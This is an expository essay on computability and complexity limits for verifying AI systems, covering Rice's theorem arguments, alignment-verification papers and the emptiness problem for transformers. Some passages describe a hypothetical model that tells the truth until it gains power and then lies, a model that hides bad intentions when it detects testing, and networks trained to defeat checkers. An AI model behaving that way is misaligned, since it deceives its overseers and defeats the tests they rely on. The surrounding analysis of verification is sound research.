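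Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that this limited question is NP-complete when the matrices can be of any size. We can check a proposed product quickly, with k − 1 multiplications. Finding a product that equals zero is as hard as a large family of other search problems, and every known method for these takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof starts from one of these problems, where we must choose true or false for each of n variables so that a list of conditions holds. One matrix stands for "true" and the other for "false", so a sequence of n matrices represents a choice for every variable. They designed the matrices so that a product of (n + 1)(n + 3) of them can be zero only if some choice satisfies all the conditions.

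According to *Mortality*, a chapter on open problems about matrices, the question is NP-complete for a set of 3 × 3 matrices if the product may have at most K factors, where K is no larger than the number of matrices in the set. Without that limit, the question is undecidable by Paterson's theorem. The matrices are of the same kind in both cases, so the difference comes from the limit on length.

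Some questions limit the number of factors we need to try. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix measures how much it stretches areas, and the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. Each of the 5,798 fixed matrices that Quartz and colleagues use has determinant p or −p, where p is a fixed prime, so a product of five of them has determinant p^5 or −p^5. We can therefore decide whether some product equals a given matrix, because we can work out the number of factors from that matrix's determinant. When we ask only whether some product carries one given line onto another, we have no such information about the number of factors, and the question is undecidable.

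Unlimited length does not always lead to undecidability either. If none of the matrices has a negative entry, nothing can cancel, so whether a product is zero depends only on which entries of its factors are zero and which are positive. A 3 × 3 matrix has nine entries, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible patterns of zero and positive entries. If a pattern occurs twice as we multiply the factors one at a time, we can remove the factors in between without changing the final pattern. The shortest zero product, if there is one, therefore has at most 512 factors.

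Negative entries allow cancellation, so the exact numbers matter, and they can grow without limit. No computable formula then gives a length at which we can safely stop searching. If one did, we could decide mortality by trying every product up to that length. So for any computable formula, there is a list of six 3 × 3 matrices whose shortest zero product is longer than the length the formula gives.

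## The argument from Rice's theorem to neural networks

Several writers have concluded from Rice's theorem that nobody can determine what an advanced AI system will do, or whether it is safe. Applied to abilities, the argument has three premises:

1. Some AI systems can compute anything that a program can compute.
2. Having a given ability is a non-trivial behavioural property.
3. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program.

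The conclusion is that nobody can determine whether a given network has a given ability.

Rice's theorem establishes the third premise, and the other two need some qualification. The largest gap is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, which applies a theorem about all programs to a single network.

The gap is easy to miss because the phrase "a program" is ambiguous. According to *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the theorem shows that no effective method can decide "if a program will exhibit a particular non-trivial behavior". This is correct if "a program" means an arbitrary program, but not if it means a particular one. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) similarly uses Rice's theorem to derive a fundamental limit on verifying mathematical proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. This would be false as a claim about each individual proof or program,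 since tools such as Lean routinely verify individual proofs.

### Every program and one program

Undecidability is a property of a class of questions. If we ask only whether one particular program ever outputs 57, either an algorithm that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which. For the same reason, a question about one network and one ability can't be undecidable in the sense of Rice's theorem.

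A related result does apply to single programs. For any fixed set of axioms and rules that never proves anything false about programs, there is a program that runs forever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Otherwise we could solve the halting problem by running any program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or we found a proof that it never would. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the theorem alongside Rice's. The theorem gives no reason to think that a given network is one of these unprovable cases, and even if it were, stronger axioms might settle the question.

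A better repair is to ask many questions about a single system rather than the same question about different systems. Suppose a network could run any program described in its prompt, for as long as necessary. No algorithm could then tell, for every prompt, whether the network would ever output 57, because such an algorithm would answer the same question for every program. Quartz and colleagues study a similar case, in which the undecidable questions all concern one fixed list of 2 × 2 matrices.

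This version of the argument is valid, but it shows less about abilities than it seems to. The user supplies the programs, so the short description "runs any program it is given" covers every case. Some questions become trivial, such as whether any prompt would make the network output a design for a toxin. One certainly would, but it might have to contain the design or a procedure for finding one. A reviewer wants to know what the network itself contributes, and its ability to run any program doesn't show that.

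### Systems built for proof

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that someone has already written a program, called the judge, that specifies which outputs are acceptable. The judge takes an input and an output and returns yes or no. A verifier would have to determine, for any model, whether its outputs pass the judge on every input.

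To show that no such verifier exists, Melo and colleagues describe a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model gives an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier rejects the model, the model gives only outputs that the judge accepts. The verifier is wrong in both cases, just as the supposed halting checker was wrong about a program built to contradict it. Melo and colleagues stress that this result concerns "arbitrary" models. They think developers can still build particular models with guarantees, and they recommend doing so.

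Their method is to start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of work, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. To guarantee acceptable outputs, they suggest a filter that runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead releases a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then passes the judge on every input, provided the network and the judge always finish.

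Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. The filter also doesn't help someone list a network's abilities, because it guarantees acceptable outputs without revealing anything about the network. Any dangerous abilities the network had would remain if someone removed the filter.

Critics of the argument from Rice's theorem also point to programmable calculators. With unlimited memory, a calculator could run any program, and no algorithm could predict what it would display for every program a user might enter. But if its screen has room for only ten digits, it will never show an eleven-digit number. We can prove this from the calculator's design, without predicting what any program will do.

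Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts that some systems allow such proofs. His example in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which one can verify from its source code. But he argues that safety research has to deal with the worst case, which he takes to be a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and that developers will eventually have to face this case as technology advances. A defender of the argument can similarly point out that nobody has arranged the weights of present networks to make proofs easy.

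That is a serious practical difficulty, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem implies that any checker for a non-trivial behavioural property fails on infinitely many programs, since we could correct finitely many failures by adding a list of exceptions. But those might all be programs that nobody would ever train, such as the model that contains its own verifier. How often a checker would fail on trained networks is an empirical question.

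The worst case matters more when an opponent chooses the program. Yampolskiy counts deliberate malicious design among his reasons for pessimism, and someone who knew how a checker worked might well train a network to defeat it. The opponent would still need a weakness in that particular checker. Rice's theorem guarantees that some program defeats it, but that program could be much larger than any network the opponent could build.

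### Speed and degree

The argument also assumes that whether a system has an ability depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Fox denies this for many of the traits people want in AI systems. His main example is speed, which is not behavioural because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function.

Fox asks us to imagine a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers might be impressive, but the delay would affect how intelligent we thought it was. He also describes an automated bus, carrying twenty schoolchildren, that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A system that took too long to decide in nearly every such situation would not count as moral, however good its eventual decisions were. If intelligence and morality require a certain speed, they are not behavioural properties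 and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

Fox gives secrecy as another example. A program could write classified information into its memory, erase it, and then output something harmless. Anyone watching the memory would have seen the secret, so whether a system keeps secrets depends on more than its outputs. Fox therefore disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' (2021) claim that Rice's theorem makes the containment of an AI system undecidable, and he thinks the question remains open.

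Fox's point about speed also applies to abilities, because "reliably under stated conditions" normally includes a time limit. Few people would say a model can add if it took a century to do each sum.

However, a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. Fox proves this with a trait that combines a machine's number of internal states, which is not behavioural, with the requirement that the machine stop on every input.

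A time limit doesn't always remove undecidability either. Rice's proof for programs that always stop still works if the time allowed grows in proportion to the input's length, but not if one fixed limit covers all inputs. Fox is right that citing Rice's theorem is not enough, but a similar proof often gives the same result.

Abilities also come in degrees, while Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no properties. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) gives each system a score between 0 and 1 and calls it aligned if the score reaches a chosen threshold. We can do the same for abilities, for example by asking whether a program gets at least 95% of the 8,100 two-digit sums right. The threshold is arbitrary, but if some programs reach it and others don't, the property is non-trivial and the theorem applies.

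The same problem arises if we ask for an estimate instead of a yes or no. The adding program in the proof of Rice's theorem gets all the sums right if another program stops and none of them right if that program runs forever. An algorithm that could estimate every program's score to within 40 percentage points could tell these two cases apart, and so could solve the halting problem.

For a single network that always answers within a time limit, an ability is easier to assess if we treat it as a matter of degree. By testing the network on 1,000 randomly chosen sums, we can estimate its score to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, without knowing why it gets some sums wrong. The estimate applies only to the set of sums we sampled from, so we learn nothing from it about abilities that nobody has thought of testing.

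### Finite memory

The premise that some AI systems can compute anything a program can is strictly true only of a system with unlimited memory. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^M steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. We could therefore decide in principle whether it stops by running it for 2^M steps.

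Agarwal accepts this objection for current language models. They read a limited amount of text at a time and store numbers with limited precision, so they are not universal in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. For these models, Agarwal instead relies on the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The proofs that a transformer can run any program generally assume that it can write text and read it back without limit.

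One reply is that the objection applies to every computer ever built, so if it were decisive, Rice's theorem would never apply to real software. Melo and colleagues point out that the finite limit makes little difference in practice. A memory of one million bits, an eighth of a megabyte, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with 301,030 digits. They suggest 2^80 states as a more reasonable limit, but checking that many would still take a million computers 38 years at a billion states per second each.

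Melo and colleagues also argue that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. This argument is less convincing. We can find out whether a machine stops by simulating it and counting the steps, which takes only about twice its memory, so the main obstacle is time. The checker can also be a short program that someone proves correct, so we don't have to check it by going through all its states.

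The reply shows that finite memory doesn't guarantee a feasible check. But it also weakens the conclusion from "no algorithm exists" to "going through every case takes too long". The weaker claim doesn't rule out methods that avoid going through every case, such as TypeChef's joint check of all Linux kernels.

A limit on size also blocks Melo and colleagues' construction, in which a model defeats the verifier by running it on the model's own code. A network that does a fixed amount of work for each output can't run a verifier that needs more work than that, so their proof doesn't rule out a slow verifier for networks of limited size.

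Unlimited memory is also a better approximation for a program than for a single forward pass. A sorting program can sort longer lists on a machine with more memory, without any change to its code. But a transformer's number of layers is part of the network itself, so a forward pass takes the same number of layer-to-layer steps even on a bigger machine.

### All finite structures

Gumbau Mezquita has another reply to the objection from finite memory, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as twelve employees and a record of who reports to whom. We can describe these structures in first-order logic, which uses words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not", with sentences like "every employee reports to somebody". We can check whether a sentence is true in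 one finite structure by going through its objects, but Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

The proof again starts from the halting problem. We can record a program's run in a table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. For any program, we can write a sentence that requires the table to start correctly, each row to follow from the one before by the program's rules, and the program to stop in some row. A finite table makes this sentence true exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could tell whether a sentence is false in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem. Trying ever larger structures will eventually find one that makes the sentence true if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

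Melo and colleagues proposed restricting AI systems to finite machines that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies that we could then check any one configuration of hardware and environment, but no algorithm could certify a safety property across all finite configurations.

The reply doesn't affect whether we can decide what one fixed network does. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this in a corollary stating that exhaustive search can decide whether a specific finite structure is safe. The undecidability arises because structures can be any size. If we set a maximum size, only finitely many essentially different structures remain, and we can in principle check them all.

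Letting the environment grow without limit while the network stays fixed does not make Rice's theorem apply to a single forward pass. In one pass, the environment can affect the network only through its input. If input length has a maximum, there are finitely many inputs, so checking them all covers every environment, however large. The same reasoning does not extend to a long interaction, because the environment's later states then depend on what the network did earlier.

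Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee for all configurations because an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, might rewrite itself. The paper proves that, for certain ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve the program's status as safe or unsafe. This result is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping that status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe until its behaviour has stopped changing.

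Like the original argument, that inference moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about one. Suppose a program outputs the number 2, and every day it rewrites itself so that its output is larger by 2. Its behaviour never stops changing, but we can prove that it will never output an odd number. Some self-modifying systems will have no such proof, and finding one may be very hard for a system that anybody would want to use. But the theorem doesn't show that such proofs are always impossible.

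For a single network, Gumbau Mezquita's warnings about the amount of computation required matter more. Chess has a finite number of positions, about 10^44 according to the paper, so an algorithm could in principle work out the best move in every one of them, but nobody could run it to the end. Checking a fixed network may be impractical for the same reason.

### What tests can't distinguish

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, reaches the same conclusion without relying on computability in his Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Everything the model did before that date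 would fit both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one.

Since we can invent endlessly many rules of this kind, Arvan concludes that no safety test can show which one a model has learned. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the problem is a lack of evidence. He describes the number of possible prompts as uncountably large, but it is finite. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time, there are about 10^5,000 full-length prompts. Testers will only ever try a tiny fraction of them, which is enough for his argument.

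Agarwal gives a mathematical version of the same worry. A simple system might take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. We call the system safe if its threshold is at most 0.05. A safe system with threshold 0.04 and an unsafe one with threshold 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart. More tests make the gaps between tested inputs smaller but never remove them. Agarwal concludes that no fast checker can be both sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe system, and complete, meaning it approves every safe one.

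This conclusion holds for a checker that can only try inputs and look at outputs. A checker that can read the threshold can compare it with 0.05 without running any tests. Agarwal's definition of a verifier gives it the system itself, so it can read the threshold. In an experiment in the same paper, a method that reads the weights of a small network certifies the network's output over 49% of the region in question, which contains infinitely many inputs.

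A model that follows Arvan's rule with the date in it must respond to the date or to signs that it has gained power, and something in its weights must make it do so. Testers can also put a false date in the prompt. Arvan would reply that a model with bad intentions might recognise that it is being tested and hide them. This possibility makes his case stronger than a general doubt about learning from experience. That doubt would apply equally to bridges, but a bridge doesn't perform better because someone is inspecting it.

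He extends the argument to interpretability. He rejects Anthropic's claim to have mapped the mind of a language model by isolating millions of concepts, arguing that researchers always study a small sample of situations. The objection has some force against feature dictionaries, because a feature that responds to lies in all the passages researchers used to name it might respond to something else in text nobody has tried. It does not apply to a proof based on the weights, which would cover every permitted input, including those from situations that have never occurred.

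## What can be decided about a transformer of fixed depth

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever. A forward pass always finishes, so we can find out what a network outputs for one input by running it.

We do have to specify how we run the transformer. This includes the rule for choosing a token from the final probabilities, such as always taking the most probable one. It also includes the order of additions, because computers round after each one, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in fine-tuned language models and checked whether any prompt in a set of 4,096 revealed them. In one of 48 cases, the answer for the whole set depended on whether they ran the prompts in batches or one at a time. When they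 repeated the one-at-a-time runs in the same order, they got the same outputs.

It is harder to determine what a network does on all inputs. Even for programs that always stop, questions about behaviour can be undecidable if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. For networks, the standard question of this kind is the emptiness problem, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given network produce a given output. Most results concern encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. For a language model, "accept" can mean that a particular token is the most probable next one.

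Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) point out in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that many other questions reduce to this one. Suppose a network should accept only texts in which a value directly follows every key. To verify this, we ask whether it accepts any text in which some key has no value directly after it.

### Circuits of constant depth

Computer scientists describe what a forward pass can compute by comparing it with a circuit, which is made of gates that each compute a simple function of bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output.

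A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so each input length needs its own circuit. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no questions that such a family of circuits can answer when the depth stays below the same limit for every length and the number of gates grows only polynomially, for instance with the square or cube of the length. (A simple procedure must also generate the circuits.) For example, a single majority gate can tell whether a text of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. Without majority gates, no family of circuits within these limits on depth and size can do this.

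Transformers fit this description because their number of layers does not depend on the input length. Attention computes weighted averages over all positions, and circuits with majority gates can add and divide many numbers at constant depth. We can therefore replace each layer with a constant-depth circuit and stack the circuits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) places transformers in TC0 if the number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that squaring the length doubles the bits. With a constant number of bits, transformers need no majority gates. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that they stay in TC0 even if the number of bits grows polynomially with the length. These results apply to a single pass, in which the model does not write text and read it back.

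TC0 probably excludes some simple tasks. One is to evaluate a formula such as

(0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1)

which is true. Transformers can check that the brackets in such formulas match, but Chiang explains that they can't evaluate all of them unless TC0 equals a larger class called NC1. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

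A limit of this kind applies only to inputs of unlimited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied tasks such as tracking which of a few states a system is in after a long series of changes. Some of these tasks are beyond TC0 if it differs from NC1. They proved that the number of layers required grows only with the logarithm of the input length. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for inputs of 107 tokens, and 80 layers for inputs of 440,000. A task outside TC0 may therefore still be possible at every length that a particular model can read, so we can't use the limit to cross it off a list of that model's abilities without testing.

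### Easy to run, hard to analyse

Even if transformers are limited to TC0, their behaviour may still be hard to determine, because a function can be very simple to compute on any one input and yet hard to analyse over all inputs.

Equations in whole numbers show why. To check a proposed solution of

x³ + y³ = z³ + 42

we need only a few multiplications and additions, all of which are in TC0. Yet mathematicians found a solution only in 2019, and its numbers have 17 digits. Hilbert asked in 1900 for a method that would determine, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Matiyasevich, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson, proved that no such method exists.

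*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a result about very simple transformers. These networks have no information about token order, and each position attends equally to all positions. They can use only how often each token occurs, but this is enough to check equations. The text represents a proposed solution, with x copies of the token a, y copies of b, and so on, and the network accepts it if the counts solve the equation.

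The main step is to multiply counts by taking averages. Consider the text "aaabb" with an end marker, which makes six positions. Averaging over them gives the frequency of a, 3/6. Next, every position that holds a b keeps this value, and every other position replaces it with zero, which takes one ReLU neuron. Averaging again gives

(3/6 + 3/6) / 6 = (3 × 2) / 6²

The numerator is the product of the two counts. More layers can multiply this product by more counts, and the end marker, which occurs exactly once, supplies the constants. The network can then add up the terms of any polynomial p and check whether the total is positive. To test whether p is zero, it checks whether 1 − p² is positive, which works because p is always a whole number.

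An algorithm that solved the emptiness problem for these networks would therefore determine which equations have solutions. Two attention layers are enough, because we can break up long products by introducing extra tokens. For example, if a new token must occur exactly x × y times, we can write xyz as the product of two counts. The result no longer holds with one layer. The two-layer result also holds for softmax attention, which real models use, because softmax gives equal weights when all scores are equal.

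The construction needs numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. In a text of n tokens, the network has to distinguish fractions that differ by about 1/n², but a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. Precision that grows logarithmically with n is enough, so the undecidable networks are all within TC0.

### Degrees of difficulty

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to solve a decidable problem grows with the length s of the problem's description, which here is mostly the size of the network. Polynomial growth, like s² or s³, counts as feasible, while exponential growth, like 2^s, does not.

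A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that is at most polynomially long and quick to check. Whether a network accepts any text of up to 1,000 tokens is in NP, because an accepted text is itself the proof and one forward pass checks it. For NEXPTIME, the proof may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. EXPSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. A machine with M bits of memory can go through 2^M states, so it may take doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^s) steps for an input of size s.

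A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NEXPTIME-complete and EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proved to take more than polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

The table gives the main results on emptiness, including those from *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) and one on ordinary feed-forward networks from *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Several results assume hard attention, in which a head takes information only from the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, average hard attention takes their mean, and unique hard attention picks the first or the last.

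| Network | Inputs | Emptiness problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, equal attention, no position information, at least logarithmic precision | Any length | Undecidable | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| Average hard attention, detailed position information, at least logarithmic precision | Any length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| The same | Up to a limit written as a row of strokes | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
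| The same | Up to a limit written in binary digits | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Fixed precision, position information that repeats | Any length | Decidable, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Fixed precision, any position information | Any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Unique hard attention, including with fixed precision | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
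| One-layer feed-forward network with ReLU neurons | Lists of numbers within simple limits | NP-complete | *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* |

(Strictly, for NP and NEXPTIME these labels belong to the question whether some input exists, the emptiness problem with its answer reversed.)

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove undecidability with texts that describe a triangle of tiles, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Rules specify which tiles may be neighbours and which tiles must come first and last. A four-layer encoder can check whether a text follows these rules. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text. The third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results at the last position. Each row can record one step of a program's run, so no algorithm can determine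 for every set of rules whether a valid triangle exists.

### What a limit on length or precision changes

With a length limit, an algorithm can try every text up to that length. The table's two entries for this case differ only in how we write down the limit, and the question is the same for any particular network and limit. The number 1,000 takes 1,000 tally strokes but only ten binary digits. An accepted text of 1,000 tokens therefore counts as a short proof when measured against the strokes, but an exponentially long one when measured against the binary digits.

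With fixed precision, every number in the network has a constant number of bits. Texts can still have any length, but attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations. We can therefore cut some stretch out of any long enough text without changing the output, much as we could shorten products of matrices without negative entries. If the position information repeats every p tokens, the length of the stretch must be a multiple of p, so that the remaining tokens keep the same position information. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if such a network accepts at least one text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size, so an algorithm can stop searching at that length.

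The same divide appears when we ask how long the examples in a test need to be. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) looked for a length that guarantees that a model that has learned to be right on all inputs up to that length is also right on longer ones. For fixed-precision transformers, we can compute such a length, but it is exponential, and the paper proves that no general bound can be much smaller. For C-RASP, a small programming language for counting tokens whose programs we can convert into transformers, no algorithm can compute such a length, even for programs with two layers.

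### A four-bit counter

The result of Bergsträßer and colleagues is about networks with unique hard attention, for which the shortest accepted text can be far longer than exponential. Their construction starts with a small example, a network that accepts only texts that count from 0 to 15 in binary, with a letter after each number:

0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

In addition, an a or a c may stand only next to a b, and a b only next to an a or a c.

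At each # sign, the network checks whether the number just before it is one larger than the previous number. It first collects the four digits before the sign. One attention step then finds the nearest earlier # and retrieves the four digits collected there. When we add 1 to a binary number, the rightmost 0 becomes 1, every digit after it changes from 1 to 0, and every digit before it stays the same. For example, 0101 becomes 0110, and 0111 becomes 1000. The rightmost 0 can be in any of four places, so the network has four cases to compare. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111.

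In one more attention step, each letter attends to the nearest earlier letter, and the network checks whether the pair is allowed. Each step covers at most two neighbouring blocks, but together the checks ensure that every accepted text contains all 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total.

With n digits instead of four, the network has n cases with n comparisons each, so its size grows roughly with n². The accepted texts contain 2^n blocks, so their length grows exponentially. With 20 digits, each text has more than 23 million symbols.

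Bergsträßer and colleagues get much longer texts by using the counter to number the columns of a grid. A text now consists of many rows, each with its blocks numbered from 0 to 2^n − 1. Tiles replace the letters, one per block. The network compares each tile with the one before it, as it did with the letters. It also has to compare the tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, which may be millions of symbols away. Attention can find that tile because it is in the most recent earlier block with the same column number.

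Such a grid can record a program's run, like the table in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Here the program runs on a computer with 2^n memory cells. With suitable tile rules, the network accepts exactly the texts that record a complete run.

The last step is to choose a program that takes a long time. Bergsträßer and colleagues use one that fills its memory with 2^n zeros, treats them as a single binary number, and adds 1 until every digit is 1. The program is short but goes through 2^(2^n) numbers. The shortest text the network accepts therefore has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, although the size of the network grows only polynomially with n. That is at least 65,536 symbols for n = 4 and at least 2^256, or about 10^77, for n = 8.

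For every program that stays within 2^n memory cells, we can build a network that accepts some text exactly when the program finishes, so emptiness is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE. The same is true of deciding whether two such networks accept the same texts. The proof depends on heads that attend to the most recent match. If heads can attend only to earlier positions and always pick the first match, the problem drops to NEXPTIME.

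The construction also shows that converting a network into a more readable form can make it impossibly large. A finite automaton, for example, is a list of states with a rule for which state follows each symbol. We can quickly tell whether it accepts anything by tracing which states can be reached from its starting state. But if an automaton accepts any text at all, it accepts one with no more symbols than the automaton has states, so an automaton equivalent to the network for n = 8 needs at least around 10^77 states.

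### Where the difficulty comes from

Emptiness can be hard even without attention. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* shows that the problem is NP-complete for feed-forward networks with a single layer and very simple conditions on inputs and outputs. The difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLU neurons can be on or off, not from the infinite number of possible inputs. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input if there is one. But 100 neurons have 2^100, or about 10^30, patterns of on and off, so practical verifiers try to rule out many patterns at once.

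For attention, Feng and Stiller locate a point at which the problem becomes hard. Take a single attention head that reads the whole text, and suppose that each token's attention weight depends only on the token and its position. The head computes a weighted average A/B, where A and B are sums with one term for each token and B is positive. The network gives the output in question if

c + A/B > 0

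for some constant c. Multiplying by B turns this into cB + A > 0, which is a plain sum over the tokens. To make the sum as large as possible, we can choose the best token at each position separately. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, that takes 10^8 evaluations. Feng and Stiller show that the problem remains feasible if earlier layers mix information only between nearby tokens.

With two heads, the condition becomes

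c + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ > 0

With two heads, multiplying out gives products such as A₁B₂, so the best choice at one position depends on the choices at all the others. Deciding whether any input gives a particular output is then NP-complete. The hard cases for two heads can depend on differences so small that rounding removes them, but two layers with one head each give hard cases with larger differences. Even GPT-2 Small has 144 heads in twelve layers, so the fast method does not apply to it.

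An input that makes a network reveal a secret is a short proof that the network can do so. There may be no equally short proof that no such input exists. Feng and Stiller point out that no method of proof can give a short, quickly checkable proof for every network that never reveals its secret, unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. Rice's theorem involves a similar asymmetry, but here it affects the length of a proof instead of whether a search can ever finish.

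### From constructed networks to trained ones

Emptiness is undecidable even for transformers with two layers, so fixing the depth alone does not make it decidable. It becomes decidable if precision is also fixed, or if length is limited. Real models have both fixed precision and a length limit.

The longest texts in these proofs therefore have little practical importance. No model could read 10^77 symbols, so the network for n = 8, if built, would reject every input anyone could give it. A reviewer who cares only about prompts that fit into the model can ignore the case with such long texts and consider only the NP-complete one.

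That case still has far too many prompts for exhaustive search. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. At a billion forward passes a second, running every three-token prompt would take about twelve days, and running every four-token prompt would take more than 3,000 years.

NP-completeness, like undecidability, is a property of a whole class of questions and comes from the hardest ones. A method faster than exhaustive search may therefore still work on a given network. Researchers built all the hard networks above by hand to encode equations, tiles or programs. Anyone who knows how the counter network works can say at once which texts it accepts.

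Some of the hardness results may not apply to softmax attention, the kind that real models use. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange rely on hard attention and leave open whether their results carry over to softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work. The undecidability result in *The Counting Power of Transformers* covers softmax, but it needs precision that grows with the input.

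It is also unclear whether training would ever produce such networks. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn very compact solutions like theirs. There is some evidence that training favours fixed-precision transformers, for which the emptiness problem is at least decidable. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes it as well established that trained transformers do well on longer inputs when a fixed-precision transformer could express the task.

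However, networks can learn some parts of the undecidable construction. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax encoders to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 tokens, the length used in training, and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. Learning one inequality approximately falls far short of checking a difficult equation exactly, but the experiment makes it harder to claim that training could never produce anything close to the construction.

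There is almost no direct evidence on how hard the emptiness problem is for trained language models. The closest is Feng and Stiller's experiment with planted secrets, which measured how often a partial search fails. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and secret, at least one of the 4,096 prompts revealed the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would be expected to miss every revealing prompt in about 41% of those 30 combinations. Feng and Stiller could calculate this only because 4,096 prompts are few enough to run them all.

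## What changes when a model reads its own output

The results on circuits and emptiness concern a single forward pass, which produces one token. To write an answer, a language model adds that token to the text, runs again on the longer text, and repeats this until it produces a token that means "stop". Researchers call the text written before the final answer a chain of thought. Each pass goes through the same number of layers, but a longer answer takes more passes, so the computation that produces an answer has no fixed depth.

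Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get from the last layer back to the first only through a token the model writes. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 to choose from, but the model can write many of them. To evaluate (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), for example, it can write that the first bracket is 0, then that the second is 1, and then that 0 OR 1 is 1. Each step is easy, however long the formula is. A transformer probably can't evaluate all such formulas in one pass, so writing down intermediate results extends what it can compute.

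### Using text as a tape

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells with one symbol each, a head that is on one cell at a time, and a state. At every step, a rule determines from the state and the symbol under the head which symbol to write there, which way to move the head, and which state comes next. Any algorithm can run on such a machine.

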